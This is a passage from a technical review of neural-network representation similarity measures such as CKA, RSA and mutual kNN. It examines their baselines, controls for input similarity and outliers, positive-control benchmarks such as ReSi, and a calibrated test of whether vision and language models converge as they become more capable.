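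The way researchers randomise the weights can change the baseline. Heap and colleagues tested both Pythia's original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The new weights gave results closer to the trained model's, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the scale of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A network with its starting weights therefore differs from a trained one in scale as well as in what it has learned, and matching the mean and variance removes the difference in scale.

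### Removing the inputs' own similarity

Untrained networks resemble each other partly because they preserve similarities between their inputs. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will usually get similar activations in the early layers of any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses regression to remove the effect of input similarity.

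Let K and L be the two networks' tables of inner products between inputs, and let G be the same kind of table calculated from the raw inputs, such as pixels. The method subtracts from K the multiple of G that fits it best:

adjusted K = K − aG, with a = Σ KᵢⱼGᵢⱼ / Σ Gᵢⱼ².

It does the same for L and then computes CKA between the adjusted tables. Subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which no real set of vectors could produce, so Cui and colleagues drop those eigenvalues and rescale the rest. For RSA, they subtract squared distances between inputs in the same way and then compute a rank correlation, which doesn't need the eigenvalue step.

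If all three tables are centred, the result before the eigenvalue step follows the formula for a partial correlation. Let r be the CKA between the two networks, and g and h the CKA of each network with the inputs. Then

adjusted CKA = (r − gh) / √((1 − g²)(1 − h²)).

Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0.90 with each other. The adjusted score is 0.72 if each has a CKA of 0.80 with the pixels, and 0.14 if each has a CKA of 0.94 with them. Identical networks still score 1, unless their tables are exact multiples of the input table, which leaves nothing to compare.

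Cui and colleagues' first example uses the early layer of ResNet image networks and 20 pictures. Two "random" networks, made by adding strong noise to a trained network's weights, had a CKA of 0.99 with each other. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images had a lower CKA, 0.95. After adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order. The example is small, and chance may account for part of the remaining 0.43. The adjustment doesn't replace debiasing, because the formula would still give 0.33 if three unrelated tables all had a chance CKA of 0.50 with one another.

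In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify related networks. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a network trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection. They used the scores of pairs drawn from 50 noisy networks as the null distribution, and counted how many of the 50 trained pairs scored above its 95% interval at each stage of the network.

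| Block | CKA | Adjusted CKA | RSA | Adjusted RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment helped most in blocks 3 and 4, where raw CKA did not distinguish trained pairs from random ones. When the random networks were instead made by shuffling the trained weights, raw CKA detected all the pairs in block 3 and 28% in block 4, while adjusted CKA again detected all pairs in both blocks. Almost nothing worked in the deeper blocks, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the networks do differ there because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

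The adjustment also made CKA agree better with differences between datasets. When a language model is fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, a larger change of language should move it further from its starting point. With the adjustment, the rank correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models rose from −0.36 to 0.92. In a similar test on images, it rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The adjustment barely improved predictions of whether two networks would be equally accurate on corrupted images, raising the average correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

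One limit is that the regression assumes a linear effect of input similarity. Adding higher powers of input similarity hardly improved the fit, but the small gains came in deep layers, where a linear effect is least plausible. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input table improved detection in deep blocks, but it also discarded everything the earlier layers had computed.

Regressing out input similarity can also remove a representation that two networks really share. Suppose both networks learn to separate images of forests from images of seas. Colour already separates these images to some extent, so the regression attributes part of the networks' agreement to the input. But a network could have discarded colour, and both may have kept it because of training. The regression cannot distinguish similarity that any network would pass on from similarity that training preserved.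 Untrained networks can help, because if they lose a separation that trained networks keep, training probably maintained it.

Subtracting input similarity is a bigger problem for text than for images. Captions of two dogs usually share the word "dog", and subtracting word overlap would remove much of what the captions mean. An image network and a language model also take different inputs, so they have no common table of input similarities. Researchers could subtract both pixel similarity and word overlap from both networks' similarities, but a low score after that would be hard to interpret.

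### Pixels, word frequency and caption length

A simple feature, such as brightness or caption length, can serve as a control model. A researcher can treat it as a representation with a single column, compare it with each network, and see how much of the similarity it reproduces. The regression can also use a table built from that feature.

Pixels explain little of the agreement between the late layers of vision models. Mahner and colleagues studied the layer just before the output and found that the main components of the pixels scored no higher than noise. They also measured how well each dimension could be predicted from 18 image statistics, such as contrast, edges and colour, and from the meaning of the object names. A dimension's universality was unrelated to how well the image statistics predicted it (correlation 0.00) but clearly related to how well meaning did (0.62 with word embeddings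 and 0.68 with a hand-built taxonomy of words). Agreement was higher in early layers, with a mean universality of 0.377, and human raters judged only 3% of the dimensions there to be about the kind of object shown.

Caption length could contribute to measured similarity if crowded pictures have long captions and both networks respond to crowding. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) examined caption length in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, using detailed human-written captions. Across 21 language models, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have higher mutual kNN with a vision model (correlation 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after another language model had shortened every caption to about a tenth of its length, so the trend doesn't require long captions. But each target length was a fixed share of the original, so the longer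 captions could remain longer than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out relative length as a shared feature.

Word frequency is another possible control. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, find that language models and text-embedding models agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. They attribute this to noisier representations of words that are rare in the training data. Two samples of words could therefore give different similarity scores for the same pair of models because one contains a larger share of frequent words. Reporting scores separately for each frequency band would show this effect.

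Even a feature that a network has learned can dominate a similarity score if it is easy to compute. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to report two features of their input, an easy linear one and a hard non-linear one. Both matter equally for the output, but the easy feature can account for much more of the variance in the network's representations, as *Representation Biases* explains in its discussion of the same results. The 2024 study used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Networks with more tasks in common were expected to be more similar, but the RSA results departed substantially from that pattern.

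An easy feature that carries most of the variance can dominate CKA. Suppose two networks represent the easy feature identically, and it carries 90% of the variance in each. The other 10% comes from one hard feature per network, and the two hard features are unrelated. CKA squares these shares, so it equals 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the networks share only one of the two features that each needs for its task.

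### Shuffling within categories

Two networks may agree only that animals differ from vehicles. A full shuffle destroys that agreement, so the real score looks high by comparison. Within-block shuffling, which shuffles items only within each category, preserves it and so tests only for agreement on finer distinctions.

Two hypothetical networks, X and Y, process eight pictures: a black and a white example each of a cat, a horse, a bicycle and a lorry. Both networks have a feature for kind, which is 2 for animals and −2 for vehicles. Network X also has a feature for size, which is 1 for cats and bicycles and −1 for horses and lorries. Network Y's second feature is for colour, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Within each kind, size and colour are uncorrelated.

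The numerator of CKA is 1,024, all from the shared feature for kind, and the denominator is 1,088, so CKA is 0.94. With eight pictures, we can work out the result for every pairing.

| Shuffle | Average CKA | Pairings scoring at least 0.94 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pictures | 0.21 | 1,152 of 40,320 | 0.03 |
| Within animals and within vehicles | 0.95 | 576 of 576 | 1.00 |

The pair passes the full-shuffle test but fails the within-category one. The true pairing has the lowest score that any within-category shuffle can give, because it doesn't match size with colour at all, while some shuffles match them by chance.

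The raw CKA score varies little with fine-grained agreement, since every within-category pairing scores between 0.94 and 1. Subtracting each category's average vector from its rows before computing CKA solves this. The subtraction leaves only size in X and only colour in Y, and CKA drops to 0, compared with an average of 0.17 over within-category shuffles.

Small samples make the test weak, so a real study needs many inputs per category. If Y had also represented size, the two networks would have been identical, but 32 of the 576 within-category pairings would have scored as high as the true one. The p-value would have been 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

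The result also depends on how broad the categories are. Two networks that both separate cats from horses could pass a shuffle within the animal category without agreeing on anything about individual cats. A pass shows agreement finer than the chosen categories, but testing for still finer agreement requires shuffling within narrower ones.

In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of trained vision models, about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions lay between the 1,854 kinds of object photographed. In the least universal tenth, about 71% lay within kinds. If the photographs' weights on a dimension were assigned at random, only about 8% of the variance would lie between kinds. Much of what vision models share therefore seems to concern the kind of object. Dividing the variance this way doesn't test whether models agree on the differences between the 12 photographs of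 each kind, but shuffling photographs within each kind would. Koepke and colleagues find that agreement between images and text comes close to the same-modality ceiling on broad classes but falls short of it on fine ordering within a class.

### Random directions with the same spectrum

A surrogate is an artificial representation that copies some properties of a real representation Y. To copy Y's spectrum, a researcher splits Y into principal components and replaces each component's values for the n inputs with random values that have the same variance and are uncorrelated with those of the other components. The surrogate has the same effective dimension as Y but no relation to the inputs.

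For linear CKA, a surrogate with a matched spectrum is no stricter a control than a full shuffle, because both give the same average CKA when the effective dimensions are the same. Their spread can still differ, because shuffling keeps the clusters and outliers in Y and the surrogate removes them. A surrogate is most useful as a replacement for simple noise. In Murphy and colleagues' study of brain recordings, the random numbers gave a different average from the shuffled recordings, whereas surrogates with a matched spectrum would have given the same average.

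Another control keeps the real activations but projects them onto random directions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses this baseline for subspaces that linear probes find in a language model's activations. Random subspaces of the same rank were nearly perpendicular to each other, with an average angle of 88.7 degrees. Yet activations projected onto a random subspace could have a CKA of up to about 0.2 with activations projected onto a probe's subspace. Some similarity remains because both projections come from the same activations, whose features are correlated. The baseline matches the number of directions but not the variance of the activations along them. If a probe selects directions with unusually high variance, random directions with equally high variance would be a fairer control.

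### Structure that the analysis creates

Sometimes the analysis creates similarity before any comparison takes place. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found a severe case in brain imaging, described in *Representational structure or task structure?*. They applied RSA to fMRI recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of people performing a task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. The conditions fell into three groups that matched the structure of the task. They then ran the same analysis on white noise and got nearly the same result. The table of similarities from noise explained 84% of the variance in the table from the real data, excluding the diagonal.

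The structure comes from the regression that estimates the brain's response to each condition. Let Z be a table of predicted responses, with one row per moment in the recording and one column per condition. The regression gives

estimated patterns = true patterns + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ · noise.

If the noise is independent over time with variance σ², the errors for the 16 conditions have covariance σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹, which depends on the order and timing of the task, not on brain activity. For example, if the predicted responses to two conditions are equally strong and have a normalised inner product of 0.5, their estimated patterns will have a correlation of −0.5 in pure noise. Real fMRI noise is correlated over time, which changes the false structure but doesn't remove it.

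Shuffling the conditions would not reveal the problem. Two brain regions that contain only noise but come from the same task would have similar tables. Shuffling the conditions of one region would break this match, so the test would report a significant relation. Researchers can detect the error by passing noise through the whole analysis, as Cai and colleagues did. Their Bayesian version of RSA is meant to reduce the error by estimating the similarities directly from the recordings together with a model of the noise. Some bias remains when the signal is very weak.

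Neural network activations don't need this regression, but other steps could have a similar effect. If a researcher averages activations over overlapping stretches of text, neighbouring rows will be similar in both networks because they are computed from some of the same words.

### Choosing a null for each claim

A full shuffle is enough to test whether two networks are related at all, provided that the inputs don't come in groups and the analysis doesn't mix the rows.

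The choice of control model depends on the proposed cause of the similarity between networks. If the proposed cause is training, the baseline is the similarity score between untrained networks. A claim that networks share representations of meaning rather than appearance also requires controls for input similarity and simple features, and a claim that they make the same fine distinctions requires a control that shuffles items within each category.

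To test a claim that similarity rises with capability, researchers have to recompute the control for every model in the series. Suppose that similarity between trained models rises from 0.40 to 0.60 as they grow, while similarity between untrained networks of the same sizes rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The gap stays at 0.20, so architecture could account for the whole trend. Among the 101 vision models with a reported ImageNet accuracy, Mahner and colleagues found no such trend, with a rank correlation of −0.04 between accuracy and universality.

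Rejecting a null model shows only that similarity is higher than some baseline. To establish that networks approach the same representation, their similarity must also be compared with a ceiling. Herbst and colleagues report mutual kNN above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two datasets with informative captions. On the same datasets, CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, scored 0.32 and 0.29, and a newer model of the same type scored 0.41 and 0.45. Pairs of models within one modality reached about 0.5.

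Mahner and colleagues estimated a ceiling on agreement by repeating their decomposition on the same model, which gave a median of 0.84. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, or 64% of that ceiling. Retraining each model from scratch would probably lower the ceiling, so the networks may be closer to it than 64%.

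## How the scores perform where the right answer is known

Baselines and control models guard against false positives, but researchers also need to know whether a score detects real similarity. They test this with positive controls, which are comparisons where they know in advance that two representations are similar or how much they differ. They usually compare networks of the same architecture trained from different random seeds, corresponding layers of such networks, or a representation and copies of it degraded by a known amount.

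### Degraded copies and corresponding layers

*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) describes a test that adds noise of increasing variance to Gaussian data and compares each noisy copy with the original. Variants of CKA gave different results on the same data, depending on the kernel, the estimator, and whether the final score was a cosine or an angle.

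Suppose a representation has 1,024 features of equal variance, and its copy contains the same features plus an equal amount of independent noise. With 1,024 inputs, raw CKA is about 0.75 and debiased CKA is about 0.50. As a cosine, 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which becomes 0.33 on a scale that runs from 0 at 90 degrees to 1 at 0 degrees. All three scores fall as the noise grows, but their values for this same copy range from 0.33 to 0.75.

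In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Guessing would be right about one time in ten.

| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
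| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| RBF CKA, small bandwidth | 80.6% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result did much to make CKA popular, but it depends on the type of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every score did better than chance, and a version of CCA was among the best. Convolutional layers can have more features than there are inputs, which probably explains part of CCA's failure in the original test.

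The test also checks only the order of the scores. A measure could pass if corresponding layers scored 0.51 and all others 0.50.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a score should change when a network loses or gains an ability (sensitivity) and stay the same when a change has no effect on what the network can do (specificity).

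The first test of specificity used five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA and Procrustes distance did better, although Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the remaining activations, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detected once the distance between the altered layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random seeds.

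| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the layer had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance before CKA detected the damage. This happens because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose ten of 768 directions carry 5% of the variance each, and the other 758 share the remaining half. Deleting those 758 directions removes half of the variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for representations scaled to the same size, rises to 0.59.

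Ding and colleagues then replaced these thresholds with a more general test. They collected many versions of a network, took the most accurate as a reference, and measured how much every other version differed from it in representation and in accuracy. If a score is good, the versions it rates as further from the reference in representation should generally also be further from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of these tests.

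| What varied | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Sentences that defeat word-matching shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Problems with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
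| Training seed (ResNet-14) | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes was the most consistent, but its lead was small. It averaged 0.58 on the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and CKA was slightly ahead on images. No score was useful for predicting the last two abilities in the table. A later study, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, deleted neurons from image networks and found that Procrustes and CKA tracked the loss of function better than CCA did.

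The fine-tuning result also casts doubt on random seeds as a positive control. The 100 models in that test performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A score of identical for every pair would have missed that difference. Seeds are a safer control when researchers have checked that the networks also behave alike on the inputs that matter to the claim.

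### How a single input can change CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied how CKA changes when some of the inputs in a representation shift together and the rest stay in place. In the extreme case, only one input shifts and becomes an outlier.

Suppose a representation X of 1,024 pictures has 25 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, so that a typical picture lies at a distance of 5 from the centre. Y is a copy of X with one extra feature, which is zero for every picture except one. A following layer that gives the extra feature no weight would produce the same output from X and Y, but the CKA between them depends heavily on how far from the centre the extra feature places that one picture.

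| Value of the extra feature | Relative to a typical distance from the centre | CKA between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 times | 0.99 |
| 50 | 10 times | 0.90 |
| 100 | 20 times | 0.46 |
| 200 | 40 times | 0.13 |
| 500 | 100 times | 0.03 |

The drop comes from the outlier's inner product with itself, which grows with the square of its distance. At a distance of 100, that entry in Y's table of inner products is about 10,000, while the other diagonal entries are about 25. CKA squares the entries in its denominator, so this one outweighs the million or so others combined. Mutual kNN with ten neighbours stays at about 0.999, because the outlier drops out of only about ten other pictures' lists of neighbours.

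Debiased CKA would stay at 1 in this example, since it leaves out each input's similarity with itself. But if a second picture also has a value of 100 on the extra feature, the two outliers become extremely similar to each other, and debiased CKA drops to about 0.34.

Davari and colleagues derive the limit for any group of inputs that moves very far in one direction. Let S be the inputs that stay in place, ρ their share of all inputs, and D the effective dimension of X. Then

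CKA → ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean squared length of all rows) · √D.

One test of CKA used 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube away preserves all the distances within each cube and keeps the two groups separate, but CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. In theory, it approaches about 0.11 as the distance between the cubes grows.

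A more realistic test used the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and shifted the representations of one class of images without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell almost to zero, although the same classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly with either version. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a raw linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

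Outliers can also create similarity. If two unrelated networks of the kind in the table both place the same picture 20 times further from the centre than usual, their CKA is about 0.80. A permutation test would not reveal the problem, because almost every shuffle pairs the outlier with an ordinary picture. The shuffled scores are around 0.01, so the real score looks highly significant, even though what the networks share concerns only one input in 1,024. A simple check is to remove the few inputs furthest from the centre and recompute the score.

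A few dominant inputs can produce high CKA between the layers of a trained network. Several papers had reported that the later layers of very wide or deep networks formed a large block in which every layer had high CKA with the others. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original. They made all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree. In the network with artificially similar layers, training had pushed part of one class far away from the other images, although the procedure did not specify this.

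These networks were built to mislead, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications. But the outliers that Nguyen and colleagues reported arose in ordinary training, so researchers should check for outliers before treating a large change in CKA as a change in what networks have learned.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests a newer score based on maps between the neighbourhood structures of two representations. The score matches layers about as well as CKA. Under shifts like those Davari and colleagues used, it drops at first and then stays near 0.78. This stability is useful only if the score still falls when a network loses an ability.

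### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use networks that differ only in their random seed. One test correlates the similarity scores with differences in accuracy, and the other correlates them with differences in individual predictions.

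Three more tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained under different conditions, and check whether networks are more similar within a group than across groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial clue indicates the answer, or how strongly the training data is altered. The sixth test checks whether layers within a network are less similar the farther apart they are.

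The next table gives the results for one language model and one image network. Jaccard similarity is similar to mutual kNN, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear on either neighbour list.

| Test | CKA, BERT | CKA, ResNet18 | Procrustes, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet18 | Jaccard, BERT | Jaccard, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
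| Prediction difference | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means that every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With five groups of five networks, 50 of the 300 pairs come from the same group, so random scores would give an area of about 0.17.

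No measure did best on every type of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. Preprocessing also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size scored 0.49 and 0.86 on BERT's random-label test.

The results support using more than one kind of score, but they are little help in choosing which score to trust when comparing a vision model with a language model. Each test compares networks of the same architecture, so their widths match and differences in chance level largely cancel. A measure could therefore rank first in ReSi even if its score for unrelated networks rises with their width. The behavioural and group tests also use only the last hidden layer, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that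 networks that behave identically may still differ internally.

Khandait and Gerken (2026) later used ReSi to test new measures in *From Layers to Networks*. They turn a network's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input. Taking several steps brings out coarser structure, and multiplying the tables of several layers gives one table for the whole network, which avoids the search for the best pair of layers. They report the best results to date on the two behavioural tests, for both language and images, but this doesn't establish that the new measures are best for every purpose.

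*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead took model family as the right answer. It compared 35 vision models from six families, such as convolutional networks and Transformers, and measured how clearly each score separated pairs within a family from pairs across families. The gap between the two averages, divided by their typical spread, was 3.95 for RSA, 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear regression. But if different families do converge, a score that detects the convergence will separate them less well and rank lower, so this criterion is a poor guide to choosing a score for testing convergence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion rests on human intuition and that models from different families may converge.

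### Reading a score between chance and a ceiling

Positive controls also supply a ceiling, the score that pairs reach when they ought to agree. Neuroscientists use the same idea because people's brains respond differently to the same picture, so no model can match all of them perfectly. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes its noise ceilings as indicating the highest alignment to expect, given the differences between participants.

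Trained networks normally have no measurement noise, so repeating the measurement would put the ceiling at 1. A more useful ceiling comes from training the network again with another seed, or from comparing two good models of the same modality. Researchers can then express a score as

fraction of the ceiling = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

Suppose two wide networks have a raw CKA of 0.85, with a chance level of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.90. Their score is halfway between chance and the ceiling. Dividing 0.85 by 0.90 without subtracting chance would give 94%, which would make the networks look almost as similar as they could be.

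For low scores, the ceiling matters more than the chance level. Koepke and colleagues' mutual kNN of 0.135 is 13% of the way from chance to 1, but it would be 32% of the way from chance to a ceiling of 0.40. Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score uses 1 as its upper end, so it can make two networks look dissimilar even when two training runs of the same network would not agree much more.

The ceiling has to come from the same inputs, preprocessing and layer search as the score, and it has to be measured again for each model size. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds became more similar as their layers grew wider, with CKA approaching 1. If the ceiling rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the similarity between two kinds of network rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and chance is near zero, the similarity stays at half the ceiling. Poor reference models that disagree with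 each other set a low ceiling, so any other pair scores well against it.

### Whether similarity has a true scale

All these tests assume that some particular difference matters, but researchers don't agree on which differences do. Kornblith and colleagues call the measurement of similarity "an ill-defined problem", and Klabunde and colleagues write that it lacks a general ground truth. For example, a researcher who wants to transfer a classifier between networks has reason to ignore a shift that leaves the classes separable, while one who studies distances between inputs has reason to count it.

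The objection rules out reading a CKA of 0.60 as "60% similar" and weakens comparisons between different scores. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares a language model's activations for English sentences and their Italian translations. CKA was mostly far higher than neighbour overlap, and for one way of combining the words it was very high in the first layers, where the other measures were low. But all the measures peaked in the same middle part of the network, so the choice of measure did not change the conclusion about where the two languages agree most.

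The objection applies less to claims about order than to claims about amounts. If CKA rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 1.00, the two steps look equal. Expressed as angles, the same scores are 26, 18 and 0 degrees, and the second step is more than twice as large as the first. Similarity increases on both scales, but whether convergence looks steady or accelerating depends on the researcher's choice of scale.

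## Trained vision and language models after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, but calibrated each score against shuffled inputs. They used 1,024 images and captions from the same Wikipedia dataset and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. The language models came from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models came from five: classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, MAE and DINOv2 models that learned from images without labels, and CLIP models with and without extra training on classification.

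The representations had between about 190 and 8,192 features, or 0.19 to 8 features per input, so the chance level of CKA could differ widely between pairs of models. Like Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues took the best score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. They calibrated that maximum by shuffling all layers together and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 204 model pairs.

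### The trend with language capability

To test the claim that similarity rises with capability, Gröger and colleagues ranked the language models by how well they predict text and correlated this ranking with the similarity scores, before and after calibration. For the scores that take longest to calibrate, they used only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model.

| Score | Model pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
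|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Calibration removed much of the trend from every global score but left it in the local scores. The pattern was the same when Gröger and colleagues replaced the ranking with the text-prediction measure itself, and when they accepted a false-positive rate of 1% or 10% instead of 5%.

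The RV coefficient is the same statistic as linear CKA, so those two rows differ only in which vision models they include. After calibration, the correlation is 0.45 with all 17 vision models and 0.31 with the four DINOv2 models. The exact values therefore depend a good deal on the choice of models.

### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves open

A correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and 204 pairs say less about it than their number suggests, because capability takes only 12 values, one for each language model. For 12 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.17 to 0.81. The interval around 0.84, the value for mutual kNN, runs from about 0.51 to 0.95. The data are therefore compatible with no global trend and also with a fairly strong one. (The difference between the local and global trends is more certain than the overlap of these intervals suggests,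 since both come from the same models.)

Differences among the vision models also weaken the correlation. Averaging each language model's scores over the 17 vision models would remove this scatter and make the correlation stronger than 0.45.

A correlation measures how closely the scores follow a line, not how steep the line is. If calibrated similarity rose linearly with capability from 0.100 to only 0.102, the correlation would still be 1. With k = 100, mutual kNN has a correlation of 0.79 with capability even though it levels off among the larger language models. The plotted scores are more informative here. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size.

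After calibration, the global scores still support the claim that the networks are related, but they give little support to the claim that similarity grows with capability. All 204 pairs remain significant for the global scores, and on their project page Gröger and colleagues describe what is left of CKA as "a small genuine global signal".

The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated representations of any width, so width alone should not create a trend. Yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, which means calibration removed something other than the average effect of width.

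One possible explanation is the search over layers, since deeper models offer more layer pairs. For Gaussian data, the best of 768 independent pairs would average only about 0.0045, so the search could explain the trend only if the scores were tiny or if outliers made chance scores much more variable. Outliers could also make the correction too strong, because a single layer pair with highly variable chance scores can set the threshold for a whole model, even if the best score came from other layers. Choosing the layers on half of the inputs and computing debiased CKA on the other half would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, the 0.65 is a reason not to treat the global trend as purely an artefact of width.

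Calibration also can't separate capability from size. Larger language models are usually wider, deeper and better at predicting text, so a trend with any one of these could be due to the others. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of DINOv2 and AugReg models, the chance threshold rises with width, but wider models in a family also tend to be more capable. A cleaner test would use saved copies of one language model from different points in its training, so that width, depth and the number of layer pairs stayed fixed while capability rose. Each copy would need its own baseline because the effective dimension could still change.

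The trend in mutual kNN that remains after calibration still needs to be compared with the trend in untrained networks of the same sizes. It also needs to be compared with the trend in simple features such as caption length, which larger models may represent more clearly.

### Video models

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends to video. They compared the same language models with VideoMAE video models of four sizes on 1,024 videos. They also gave the middle frame of each video to DINOv2 and CLIP models.

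Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with language model capability. Mutual kNN rose clearly with language model capability for the two largest video models but not for the smaller ones. Gröger and colleagues suggest that a weak video model limits the agreement, however good the language model is. Further training on labelled videos of human actions also raised calibrated neighbour agreement.

This is evidence that the result does not depend on one set of images. The replication is only partly independent, because both experiments use the same 12 language models and any peculiarity of those models would affect both.

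### Do models agree on local distances?

Mutual kNN ignores how close neighbours are. To test whether models also agree on short distances, Gröger and colleagues used RBF CKA, in which the similarity of two inputs is

exp(−distance² / 2σ²).

A smaller bandwidth σ makes the score depend on closer pairs of inputs. At σ = 0.1, most pairs of models had no significant agreement after calibration. At 0.5, agreement rose with language capability at first, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At 2 and 5, agreement was significant but changed little with language capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

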